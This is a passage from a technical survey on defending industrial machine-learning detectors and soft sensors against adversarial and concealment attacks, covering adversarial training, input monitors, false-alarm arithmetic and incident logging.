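Training alternates between an inner and an outer step. For each window in a batch, the inner step searches for the permitted change that raises the model's loss the most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed windows. The new weights have different weaknesses, so the next batch needs new examples. If the inner step follows the gradient ten times, each weight update takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

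For the three-sensor detector, the inner step can be solved exactly. The solution is the white-box change, which lowers the score by 0.16 at ε = 0.1. Training therefore tends to produce weights that keep intrusions more than 0.16 above the threshold. It also shrinks the weights of sensors that add little information, because an attacker can use each of them to move the score. For a neural network, the inner step finds a harmful change but not necessarily the worst one, so training does not guarantee protection.

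### Training on examples made on other models

A network can also lower its loss in adversarial training without becoming robust. Its gradient may come to point in directions that do little harm, so attacks that follow the gradient fail while examples made on another model still work. To prevent this, developers can add adversarial examples made on other models to the training data, since these don't depend on the network's own gradient. This is called ensemble adversarial training, and it also prepares the network for the kind of attack that someone with a surrogate model is likely to use.

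*DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) applied the idea to networks that estimate how many operating cycles a simulated aircraft engine has left before it fails. Like a soft sensor, these networks output a number. The researchers trained a convolutional network as the surrogate on one dataset and used it to alter training windows from another. They then retrained seven target networks of other designs on data that included the altered windows, which made up only 1 percent of the total.

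Retraining reduced the error by 40 percent on average on test data made up entirely of adversarial examples, but made it significantly worse on unaltered data. DODEM therefore keeps both versions of each network and uses a detector to choose between them for every window. When 1 to 20 percent of the test windows were adversarial, its error was up to 64.6 percent lower than with ordinary training and up to 52 percent lower than with retraining alone.

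Gungor and colleagues call their test attacks white-box, but they made the examples on the pre-trained networks, apparently before the retraining. If so, the experiment measures how well attacks transfer from an ordinary network to a hardened copy of it. An attacker who had stolen the hardened copy could do more damage. The researchers also didn't test attacks designed to fool both the network and the detector.

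One of their results casts doubt on how much an operator gains by keeping plant data private. Attacks made with a surrogate trained on engines with a single operating condition raised the average error on engines with six conditions to 79.9 cycles, compared with only 46.7 when the surrogate was trained on the six-condition data itself. Without a comparison with random noise of the same size, it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from transfer, but the result suggests that data from a different machine may be enough for an attack.

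Adding examples from a second surrogate didn't reliably improve robustness, which rose by 7 and 1 percent on two datasets and fell by 5 and 11 percent on the other two.

### Rounding, smoothing and dropping variables

Quantization rounds each reading to the nearest of a fixed set of values. Suppose a level sensor covers 0 to 5 metres and the system rounds to 32 evenly spaced values, about 16 centimetres apart. A false increase of 5 centimetres then disappears in about 69 percent of cases, because the altered reading rounds to the same value as the true one. In the other 31 percent, it crosses a rounding boundary and grows to 16 centimetres. The average increase is still 5 centimetres, so rounding makes the attacker's changes less predictable but no smaller on average. An attacker who knows the boundaries can concentrate on readings close to them.

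Rounding also hides small changes caused by real faults. If a slow leak lowers a steady level by 5 centimetres, the rounded value will probably stay the same. Rounding to 256 values instead, about 2 centimetres apart, would reveal the leak but also let through most of the attacker's change.

A smoothing filter replaces each reading with an average of recent ones. If a single false reading is 60 centimetres too high, averaging over 12 readings reduces the error to 5 centimetres, but it does not reduce a constant shift. The filter also shrinks a genuine pressure spike that lasts one reading to a twelfth of its height. After a sudden fault, the average takes 12 readings to show the whole change, or about a minute if readings arrive every five seconds. In the benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues, the detector with a smoothing filter kept finding intrusions under attack but raised many more false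 alarms.

Variable selection removes inputs from the model, so an attacker can no longer use them. In the earlier example of a model with 100 inputs and weights of size 0.02, a white-box attack with ε = 0.1 moved the score by 0.20. If the operator drops 60 inputs and the other weights stay the same, the attack moves it by only 0.08. However, the model can no longer detect faults that show up only in those 60 signals.

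Dropping an input can even help a transferred attack. In the three-sensor example, the transferred change failed to hide the intrusion because the surrogate had the wrong sign for one input, the third sensor. Without that sensor, a white-box attack lowers the score by 0.13 rather than 0.16, but the transferred change lowers it by 0.13 rather than 0.10. If the intrusion still puts the score 0.12 above the threshold, the transferred attack now succeeds.

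A model with few inputs also depends more on each of them. Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022), in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, developed a black-box attack that changes a single variable. They choose the variable partly by using a Jacobian matrix, which lists how strongly each output responds to each input, and partly so that the altered samples don't stand out in the two-dimensional plots people use to inspect data. On the Tennessee Eastman process, the attack succeeded almost as often as the most effective gradient-based white-box attack, which changes every variable. On a dataset of steel-plate faults, it succeeded more often.

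Zhuo and colleagues then trained classifiers on these one-variable examples. They report that this defended efficiently against the attack and improved the classifiers' accuracy. An operator can use the attack to find which variables are most dangerous if an attacker manipulates them, then protect those sensors first.

### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Pozdnyakov and colleagues compared several of these methods on simulated data with 52 sensors and 28 types of fault. They trained three neural networks on windows of 32 time steps. The MLP is a plain two-layer network, the GRU has a memory for earlier readings, and the TCN applies learned filters along the time axis. Without an attack, the MLP correctly identified the process state in 88.7 percent of cases, the GRU in 90.7 percent and the TCN in 89.9 percent.

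Only one of the six attacks is a transfer attack. The attacker records the target's inputs and outputs, trains an MLP surrogate on them, and uses FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, on the surrogate to make adversarial examples. The other black-box attack adds random noise of size ε to every input value. The remaining four use full access to the target: FGSM applied directly to it; PGD, which takes several smaller steps; and DeepFool and C&W, which look for the smallest change that fools it.

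The adversarial training in the final comparison used PGD examples of many sizes up to ε = 0.3. The other four defences were:

- an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs clean readings before the classifier receives them;
- quantization to 32 values;
- gradient regularization, which penalises a network during training if its output changes quickly along the gradient;
- defensive distillation, which trains a second network on softened scores from the first.

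The researchers also proposed a combination of one-step adversarial training at ε = 0.1 with quantization, apparently to 256 values in the final comparison.

The following table gives the TCN's accuracy at ε = 0.09 standard deviations. For a level sensor with a standard deviation of half a metre, that is 4.5 centimetres.

| Defence | No attack | Random noise | Transferred FGSM | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
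|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Adversarial training | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Quantization | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.79* | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Distillation | 0.91* | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
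| Combination | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

\* Accuracy under random noise of ε = 0.015, as a stand-in for unaltered data.

The transferred attack damaged the unprotected network almost as much as the white-box attacks did. But random noise alone lowered the network's accuracy to 0.51, so the network was fragile against any disturbance of this size. The surrogate's contribution is clearer at ε = 0.03, where random noise left the accuracy at 0.83 and the transferred attack reduced it to 0.52.

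Quantization worked well against DeepFool and C&W but poorly against FGSM. This is probably because DeepFool and C&W look for the smallest change that fools the model, which rounding often removes, while FGSM makes the largest change ε allows.

The transferred attack gave these accuracies on all three networks:

| Defence | MLP, ε = 0.03 | MLP, ε = 0.30 | GRU, ε = 0.03 | GRU, ε = 0.30 | TCN, ε = 0.03 | TCN, ε = 0.30 |
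|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial training | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Autoencoder | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Quantization | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Distillation | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Combination | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

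Adversarial training is the only defence whose accuracy hardly changed on any network. Pozdnyakov and colleagues conclude that their combination of defences protects well against most attacks, except PGD with large changes to the input. The results for the MLP are less favourable. The transferred attack reduced its accuracy to 0.66 at ε = 0.03 and 0.55 at ε = 0.06, and PGD reduced it to 0.54 by ε = 0.06, which is not a large change to the input.

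### Protection against the attacks used in training

On the TCN, the combination did worse against a transferred change of size 0.03 than against one of 0.3. The network had trained on examples of size 0.1, but an attacker can choose another size. Pozdnyakov and colleagues found the same problem with one-step adversarial training alone. A TCN trained at ε = 0.1 kept its accuracy of 0.90 on unaltered data but had no protection at 0.05 or 0.2. Training on a mixture of sizes up to 0.3 protected the network against a wider range of sizes but lowered its accuracy on unaltered data to 0.78.

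The form of the change matters as well as its size. In Ghosh and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, the CorrShift attack, which shifts whole sensors by a constant amount, did severe damage even to the two adversarially trained detectors. This doesn't contradict the Tennessee Eastman figures, which came from different detectors and attacks, but it shows that adversarial training can give little protection against a kind of change it didn't include. An operator should therefore train on the changes an intruder could actually make in the plant, such as a constant offset on every sensor of one substation.

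### Defences that only withstand weak tests

A white-box attacker, who has full access to the model, can do everything a transfer attacker can, including building a surrogate. If a defence looks stronger against white-box attacks than against transferred ones, the white-box test was therefore too weak.

Defensive distillation fails this check. The distilled TCN kept an accuracy of 0.82 against PGD, but the transferred attack reduced it to 0.37, below the 0.44 of the undefended network. Distillation tends to make a network so confident that its gradient almost vanishes. Attacks that follow this gradient get no useful direction, but attacks built on the surrogate, which has an ordinary gradient, can still exploit the weaknesses that remain. Researchers call this gradient masking. The combined defence on the MLP shows a similar pattern at ε = 0.09, with an accuracy of 0.84 against white-box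 FGSM and 0.54 against the transferred version.

An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, would look for such gaps. Against quantization, for example, the attacker could enlarge a change until it survives the rounding. Quantization's high scores against DeepFool and C&W are therefore weak evidence that it would withstand an adaptive attacker.

*Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) addresses this problem for models that estimate a sequence of values from sensor data, a task close to a soft sensor's. Its method removes readings it identifies as falsified and passes the rest to the estimator. The method needs only unattacked data for training and allows for an attacker who can choose different sensors at every time step and write any values there. With suitable settings, the worst loss an informed attacker could cause was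 much smaller than with simpler processing, while performance without an attack fell only slightly. These numerical results assume one model of the attacker, but they suggest that cleaning an estimator's inputs can work even if the attacker knows about the cleaning.

The choice of measure can also make a defence look better than it is. In their bearing experiment, Gungor and colleagues transferred attacks from a convolutional surrogate to nine classifiers. They divided each classifier's accuracy before the attack by its accuracy afterwards, so a ratio of 1 means no damage. Hyperdimensional computing, which turns each window into a list of about 10,000 numbers and compares it with one such list per fault, had the best result. It averaged 1.24 and 1.30 on two datasets, compared with 1.42 for the best neural network. Some networks with convolutional layers like the surrogate's reached almost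 2.8.

But the ratio doesn't show how accurate a classifier was to begin with. A classifier that falls from 50 to 45 percent accuracy scores 1.11, which looks better than the 1.19 of one that falls from 95 to 80 percent. To choose between classifiers, operators need the accuracy of each before and after the fall.

### Lost accuracy and rare faults

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if a fault looks much like normal operation. Suppose a normal window and a fault window differ by at most 0.4 in every value, and the operator wants protection up to ε = 0.3. The window halfway between them differs from each by at most 0.2, so an attacker could produce it from either one. No classifier can label it correctly in both cases. Hardening is therefore most likely to hurt the detection of faults with weak signals, such as a leak that has just begun.

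If such a fault is also rare, ignoring it does little harm to the training objective. A classifier that never reports a fault occurring in one window out of 1,000 loses only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used 100 simulation runs for each fault and reported only overall accuracy, so their results can't show which faults a hardened network misses. Adversarial training, the autoencoder and quantization to four values each gave the TCN an accuracy of 0.76 or 0.77 on unaltered data. These different methods may all miss the same weak faults, but confirming that would require counting the misses for each fault.

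Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Take the TCN at ε = 0.09 under the transferred attack, and let p be the share of windows that an attacker alters. The ordinary network and the one with adversarial training are equally accurate overall when

0.90(1 − p) + 0.44p = 0.77(1 − p) + 0.76p.

This gives p ≈ 0.29, so adversarial training raises average accuracy only if an attacker alters more than 29 percent of all windows. For the combined defence, with accuracies of 0.89 and 0.73, the threshold is about 3 percent. No plant would be under attack that often. The case for hardening is that an error during an attack can do far more harm than an ordinary one, and an operator has to estimate how much more.

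Zhuo, Song and Ge (2024), in *Security Versus Accuracy*, seek a better balance between security and accuracy by tuning a model's hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the number of layers. Their search method, MMTPE, scores settings on both measures and uses approximate trials, which need less computation, to decide which settings to test in full. They report that fault classifiers with well-chosen settings could compete with advanced defences. An operator can therefore try ordinary tuning first, provided that the search measures security as well as accuracy.

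Adversarial training improved accuracy in the one-variable study but reduced it by 13 percentage points in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, probably because the training examples altered different numbers of variables. Examples that alter one variable are much easier for a classifier to handle than examples that alter all 52, but training on them also protects it against a much narrower range of attacks.

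### Retraining as the plant changes

A hardened model still goes out of date as the process changes. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Jia, 2026) describes how a soft sensor's estimates slowly drift away from the real process after maintenance, a change of raw material or a new control policy. Collecting samples, analysing them in a laboratory and retraining the model can take hours or days. The operator also has to make new adversarial examples from the new data and test the model again, because the old examples no longer match the process.

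Adversarial training slows each round of training. In Gungor and colleagues' bearing experiment, one network with a memory took 55 minutes to train on 7,680 samples, while hyperdimensional computing took about two and a half minutes. Using ten gradient steps per adjustment would increase the 55 minutes to roughly ten hours. Retraining on recent readings also lets an intruder who has already falsified some of them influence the new model, which is a poisoning attack.

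Jia proposes leaving the validated soft sensor unchanged and adding a layer outside it. A language model reads shift logs, maintenance records and a few process signals, and the layer corrects the sensor's estimate by a limited amount. Jia doesn't address attacks. For a hardened soft sensor, this approach would preserve the trained weights until engineers have time to retrain it properly. An intruder could falsify the logs, but the limit on the correction would restrict how far false entries could shift the estimate.

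### What theory says about a defence fixed in advance

In all of these methods, the defender finalizes the model before the attacker acts. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2026, revised from a paper first posted in 2025), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove that, for certain tasks, an attacker can fool every model published in advance within a given computing budget, but can't fool a defender who does additional computation after seeing each input. However, they constructed these tasks for the proof, each question has many valid answers, and the result depends on cryptographic assumptions.

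One of the tasks resembles a long calculation that nobody can shorten. Each question contains a point in the calculation, and a valid answer must advance it by a certain number of steps. A model published in advance can get only as far as the point reached in training. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until it fails, then encrypts the question it failed on so that it looks like any other. A defender who computes after receiving the question can continue from the point it contains. If training took a million steps, about a thousand more are enough.

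This advantage doesn't exist for classification, where every input has one correct label. If a published model and a slower, stronger method disagree about a label, at least one of them is wrong, so the defender can build the slower method into the fixed defence as a check and flag any disagreement. This check doesn't work when an input has many valid answers, because two methods can disagree and both be right. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a fault classifier or anomaly detector needs a defence that computes more after each input arrives.

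For classification, Gluch and colleagues prove that every task a model can learn with modest computing power falls into at least one of two cases. In the first, some defence withstands every attacker with far less computing power than the defender. In the second, a single attack uses natural-looking inputs to fool every defender with far less computing power than the attacker. "Far less" means below about the square root, for instance under a thousand units against a million. The attacker in this theory may submit any input, not only slightly altered ones, and the defender may flag inputs as suspicious. The proof doesn't determine which case applies to a given plant, so it doesn't show whether hardening will work there.

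Practical defences that do their computing after the input arrives have performed poorly so far. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and others, who attacked several of these defences with full knowledge of how they worked. None improved on fixed defences, and all of them increased the computation needed for each prediction.

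## Monitoring for manipulated inputs

Hardening makes false readings less harmful but does not alert the operator to an attack. A monitor runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when an input looks manipulated. Operators can usually add one without retraining the model. The main difficulty is that manipulated readings are extremely rare in a working plant, so even an accurate monitor can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

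### Four kinds of monitor

A trained monitor is a second classifier that receives the same readings as the main model. Its developers make adversarial examples, mix them with unaltered samples and train the classifier to tell the two apart. The monitor outputs the probability that someone has altered a sample and raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold. It tends to miss changes unlike those in its training data.

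A comparison monitor runs the main model twice, once on the original readings and once on a simplified copy, for example with every value rounded to one of 16 levels. Many adversarial changes are finely tuned and don't survive the rounding, so the two outputs differ. If P(c) is the probability that the model gives to class c for the original readings and Q(c) the probability for the simplified ones, the monitor can measure the difference as

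D = Σ P(c) ln(P(c) / Q(c)).

Meskini and colleagues raise an alarm if D exceeds 0.1. Suppose a model rates a window as 90 percent likely to be normal and 10 percent likely to be an anomaly. If it rates the simplified window at 60 and 40 percent, D is 0.23 and the monitor raises an alarm. If it rates the simplified window at 80 and 20 percent, D is 0.04 and there is no alarm. The monitor misses changes that survive the simplification. It also raises false alarms if simplification alters the model's output for ordinary readings.

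A statistical monitor measures how far a sample lies from past data. One such method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen variables and counts how many splits it takes to separate a sample from the rest. Unusual samples need few splits. Developers can build a statistical monitor without making any adversarial examples, but it can miss an attack that stays close to normal data, and it can raise a false alarm when a harmless change of raw material produces unusual samples.

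*DeSVig* (Li, Ota and colleagues, 2020) uses a generative model for a related check on image classifiers. A classifier names the electronic component in a photograph, and a generative network uses that name to produce a copy of the photograph. If someone has disguised a capacitor so that the classifier calls it an inductor, the copy should look like an inductor and differ from the original. If the check takes longer than 0.35 milliseconds, the classifier's answer goes out unchecked, so a monitor of this kind lets adversarial examples through when it is overloaded.

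A physical check compares readings from several sensors with a relation that must hold between them. For a tank with vertical walls,

rise in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / floor area.

The level in a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres, an inflow of 30 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 18 rises by 2 centimetres a minute. If the reported level stays flat, the discrepancy reaches 10 centimetres after five minutes. The check fails if the attacker also falsifies the flow readings to match. It must tolerate measurement error too. An inflow meter that reads 1 percent too low produces a discrepancy of 3 centimetres an hour, so an attacker could hide a false drift of about that size.

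### A comparison on charging and clean-room data

Meskini and colleagues tested trained, comparison and statistical monitors on the charging-station and clean-room data, using the same four transferred attacks as before. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with the detection rate, here the share of adversarial examples that the monitor flags:

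F1 = 2 · precision · detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

A monitor with a precision of 0.9 and a detection rate of 0.5 gets 0.64. The score comes close to 1 only if both are high. The ranges below cover the four attacks and, for monitors that use the main detector's output, all six anomaly detectors:

| Monitor | Charging | Clean room |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost trained on adversarial examples | 0.93–0.95 | 0.99 |
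| Neural network trained on adversarial examples | 0.85–0.92 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Isolation forest | 0.33–0.34 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Generative network | 0.35–0.36 | 0.28 |
| MANDA | 0.22–0.44 | 0.00–0.57 |
| Comparison after rounding to 16 levels | 0.09–0.17 | 0.14–0.79 |
| Comparison after sorting into equal-width bins | 0.12–0.28 | 0.15–0.75 |
| Comparison after Gaussian smoothing | 0.18–0.52 | 0.07–0.17 |
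| Comparison after median smoothing | 0.10–0.20 | 0.08–0.59 |

MANDA, a method from network security, checks whether the detector's answer fits the region of the data where the sample lies, and measures how much the detector's confidence varies under small changes to the sample.

CatBoost was clearly the best monitor, although it was trained only on small changes, with ε between 0.003 and 0.3. The researchers trained one version on two of the attack methods and another on a different pair. Each version recognised the methods left out of its training about as well as those it was trained on. Each check took less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and the monitor used about 3 percent of processor capacity.

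However, all four attack methods use gradients, and the researchers apparently used the same surrogate to make the training and test examples, so a monitor may learn to detect traces of that surrogate. On the charging data, it may also learn to detect the mismatched fees and energy values that the attack left, which a more careful attacker could remove.

Comparison monitors worked only with a few combinations of simplification and detector. Rounding to 16 levels gave an F1 of 0.76 to 0.79 with XGBoost on the clean-room data, but only 0.14 with the random forest. Equal-width bins reached 0.70 to 0.75 with the MLP, and Gaussian smoothing reached 0.52 with the MLP on the charging data. An operator would have to test each simplification with the plant's own detector.

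The scores are probably poor because simplifying the inputs damages the detector more than the attack does. Under the momentum attack, CatBoost found anomalies in the charging data with an average F1 of 0.77. Rounding the inputs to 16 levels lowered its F1 to 0.28. A monitor that compares outputs before and after simplification will flag many harmless samples.

Some comparison monitors were about 84 or 85 percent accurate despite their low F1 scores. Those figures would fit a set of samples of which 16 percent were adversarial. On such a set, a monitor that never raised an alarm would also be right 84 percent of the time, and one that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.28, not far below the isolation forest's.

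Meskini and colleagues acknowledge that they left out attacks that don't use gradients and didn't test what happens when the process drifts and engineers retrain the models. They also didn't measure the cost of retraining. CorrShift, the query attack that shifts whole sensors, uses no gradients, so the result of 0.99 is weak evidence of how well CatBoost would recognise it.

The test also lacks an adaptive attacker, because the researchers designed the adversarial examples to fool the anomaly detectors, not the monitors. Someone who knew about the CatBoost monitor could build a surrogate for it too and look for changes that fool both surrogates. In a 2017 paper that Meskini and colleagues cite, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images, so good scores against an attacker who doesn't know about the monitor are weak evidence of security.

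### Predicting one sensor from the others

Engineers don't have to write down every physical relation, since a model can learn them from data. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, did this for five safety-critical readings in the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, including reactor pressure. They predicted each one from 36 other sensors and nine control signals, and raised an alarm if

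|reported value − predicted value| > τ.

Each critical sensor has its own threshold τ, so an attacker who controls only the pressure sensor can falsify its reading by only a limited amount without setting off an alarm. Changing other sensors shifts the prediction, which may let the attacker falsify the pressure reading further, but it can also set off the alarms for other critical readings.

Ghafouri and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of these checks and control over a limited number of sensors. The attacker then calculated the largest false reading that would not set off an alarm. These attacks were very effective. The researchers illustrated the danger with a simulation in which falsified sensor data drove the reactor pressure past its safety limit of 3,000 kilopascals after two hours.

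Neural networks predicted the readings more accurately than linear models but often let an attacker shift a reading much further without raising an alarm. Averaging the two kinds of model didn't solve this problem. When choosing a check, an operator should therefore measure the largest such shift as well as the prediction error on ordinary data.

The researchers repeatedly lowered the threshold for the sensor where an attack could do the most harm and raised the one for the sensor where it could do the least. This considerably reduced the worst attack's effect without increasing the total number of false alarms. However, they had set that total at one an hour, which many control rooms would find too high.

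### Concealment attacks

An attacker may not need a surrogate model to hide an intrusion. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four industrial anomaly detectors with three crude disguises: recordings of normal operation, each sensor's average value, and random noise with the sensor's usual mean and spread. The attacker has to observe normal traffic beforehand but doesn't need to know the detector or the physics of the plant.

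The researchers distinguish three properties that a detector can check. Spatial consistency means that different sensors agree at the same moment. Temporal consistency means that each reading follows plausibly from earlier ones. Statistical consistency means that values have their usual average, spread and noise. A constant value passes many temporal checks, and random noise passes many statistical ones. A complete recording satisfies all three, except perhaps when it starts and stops.

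These are the detection rates if the attacker can falsify every reading that the detector uses:

| Detector | No disguise | Recording | Constant value | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of one sensor over time | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Learned rules across all sensors | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Forecast of one sensor | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Support vector machine, three sensors at two times | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

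The detector with learned rules failed against constant values because many of its rules apply only when something changes, such as a pump switching on. Falsifying just 4 of 43 sensors was enough to lower its detection rate to 0.01, even when the false values were recordings. This result doesn't hold for every design, since Erba and colleagues had found that partial recordings raised more alarms from a different detector.

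The detectors also did not reliably catch attackers who used random noise. Noise with its spread reduced to 80 percent of normal lowered the forecasting detector's detection rate to 0.05. The rule-based detector's rate fell to the same level when the attacker also replaced the actuator states with constant or impossible values, because no rule covered impossible values. Operators can add a rule that rejects any state a pump or valve can't have.

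The support vector machine resisted manipulation better because it compared several sensors with one another and each sensor's reading with its reading 100 time steps later. When Erba and Tippenhauer removed the later readings, a constant value could lower its detection rate from 1.00 to 0. When they used only one sensor at two times, every disguise lowered the rate to 0.02 or less. A check therefore needs to compare readings both across sensors and over time.

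The evidence for this design comes from only three simulated sensor values. Recordings of two of the three lowered the detection rate to 0.77, and recordings of all three lowered it to 0. The researchers also had to rebuild two of the other detectors and couldn't reproduce the published results of the rule-based one on two of its original datasets.

*Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2022) extended the study to six detectors and found them generally susceptible. For each detector, at least one simple disguise worked better than earlier attacks designed for neural networks. The earlier attacks also transferred "surprisingly well" to detectors of other types.

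A concealment attack may need little data. In one of the earlier attacks, Erba and colleagues trained a neural network on intercepted normal readings, then used it to make anomalous readings look normal. This lowered the detection rate of an autoencoder-based detector from 0.60 to 0.14 on the BATADAL data and from 0.68 to 0.31 on WADI, where about 16 hours of data were enough for the attack. The attack also transferred to two detectors with other network designs. In a live test, the detector caught four of five manipulations of the process when the readings were not disguised and none when they were.

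In a follow-up, *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Erba and Tippenhauer gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. Their attacks completely evaded a wide range of detectors while altering fewer samples than earlier black-box attacks. A detector may also be compromised before it is installed. In *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in a detector so that a particular pattern in the readings would hide an anomaly. The pattern lowered the detection rate by 0.477.

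Physical checks are still useful against these attacks because they can include sensors that the attacker doesn't control. *Hierarchical Sensor-Spoofing Defence Framework for Networked DC Microgrids via Cyber-Physical Coordination* (2026) proposes physically protecting a few critical sensors in small power networks and using them as a reference for the rest. It warns that watermarks, hidden marks that reveal tampering with transmitted data, may miss readings falsified before transmission. A protected flow meter on a separate connection would give the tank check a reference that an intruder in the level sensor's PLC can't change.

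### Attacks on the timing of data

A check on data values can miss an attack that changes only the arrival time of data. If a network intrusion detector ends one time window at 10 seconds, delaying a packet from 9.9 to 10.1 seconds moves it into the next window. The packet's contents stay the same, but the counts and averages of both windows change.

In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) tested this attack on random forests, XGBoost and neural networks with two industrial datasets. The attacker changes only the timing of their own malicious traffic, within its usual variation, and needs no queries or surrogate model. Detection got worse for traffic with enough packets to redistribute between windows but barely changed for other traffic. A query-based attack succeeded more often but needed many queries per window.

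The attacker has to estimate how long the windows are and when they start. Operators could make this harder by running the same detector on two sets of windows with different starting times, though that would need testing.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor checks one window of input data a minute, or 525,600 a year. It catches 95 percent of manipulated windows and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal ones. If an attacker manipulates 60 windows in a year, the monitor flags 57 of them, along with about 5,255 of the 525,540 normal windows. Only about 1 percent of its roughly 5,300 alarms are therefore real.

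Operators would get almost 15 alarms a day and could go months without a real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one normal window in 9,200.

This problem can go unnoticed in a laboratory test. If the test used equal numbers of normal and manipulated windows, the same monitor would have a precision of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.97. In the plant, its F1 would be 0.02 with the same detection and false-alarm rates.

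Even CatBoost's F1 of 0.99 could mean many false alarms. If its precision and detection rate were both 0.99 in a test where 16 percent of samples were adversarial, it wrongly flagged about 0.19 percent of unaltered samples. At one window a minute, that rate would produce around 1,000 false alarms a year, compared with 59 real ones.

### Requiring persistence or agreement

Operators can reduce false alarms by waiting until a monitor flags several windows in a row, or until two monitors flag the same window. In the following table, the 60 manipulated windows form six attacks of ten minutes each, and every monitor has the error rates from the example above:

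| Rule | Manipulated windows with an alarm | Normal windows with an alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 57 | 5,255 | 1% |
| Three windows in a row, independent errors | 41 | 0.5 | 99% |
| Three windows in a row, false alarms last ten minutes | 41 | 4,204 | 1% |
| Two monitors agree, independent errors | 54 | 53 | 51% |
| Two monitors agree, half of the false alarms have a common cause | 54 | 2,641 | 2% |

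If errors are independent, the chance of three false flags in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. The rule would still catch more than 99.9 percent of ten-minute attacks. But the alarm comes at least two minutes later, and the rule misses attacks that last only one or two windows.

False alarms often last for several windows, because an unusual production step or a badly calibrated sensor doesn't disappear after a minute. During seven hours of normal operation in their live test, Erba and colleagues recorded two false alarms of ten minutes each. Their detector averaged its error over five minutes, which prolongs alarms. Requiring an alarm to persist for three minutes would have removed neither, while requiring more than ten minutes might have removed both but would also miss every attack in the example.

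The acceptable delay depends on the process. In the tank example, the level rises 4 centimetres during the additional two minutes, which may be harmless. A machine that has to react within milliseconds can't wait for a second window.

Requiring two monitors to agree adds no waiting time if both check the same window. It works best if their false alarms have different causes. A physical check might raise false alarms when a flow meter needs calibration, while a trained monitor might raise them after a change of product. Two statistical monitors would probably both react to the change of product.

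Requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alarm also makes attacks easier to hide, as with voting detectors. If a transferred attack lowers one monitor's detection rate from 95 to 40 percent, the pair can catch at most 40 percent of those attacks, however good the other monitor is.

### What to log

After an incident, investigators need to know which readings were false, where they became false and how the model responded. The historian alone may not show this. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) includes test cases in which the supervisory records look normal while the control-level records contain the manipulated values.

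To reconstruct an incident, an operator should record:

- each reading as the PLC received it, and again as the SCADA system or historian received it;
- the time when a device took the reading and the time when it arrived;
- commands to pumps and valves, changes to set points, and maintenance work;
- the model's input after preprocessing, its output score and the alarm threshold;
- the version of the model and of its preprocessing software;
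- every monitor's score, including scores too low for an alarm.

If outsiders can send inputs to the model, the query log belongs with these records.

Investigators can then run the stored input through the same version of the model. If the result differs from the logged score, someone may have changed the model, the preprocessing or the log. If the result matches, they can compare the two copies of each reading. If the copies differ, the value changed after the PLC received it. If they agree, the false value may have come from the sensor, its connection or the PLC itself, and only checking it against a physical relation or a manual measurement can reveal it.

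Recording both the sending device's timestamp and the arrival time helps expose an attack on timing, since delayed data arrive later than their timestamps suggest. An intruder who controls the sending device can falsify its timestamps, so the receiving system should record arrival times using its own clock. Monitor scores too low to trigger an alarm are also worth keeping, because an attacker may have tested smaller changes for weeks before the first alarm.

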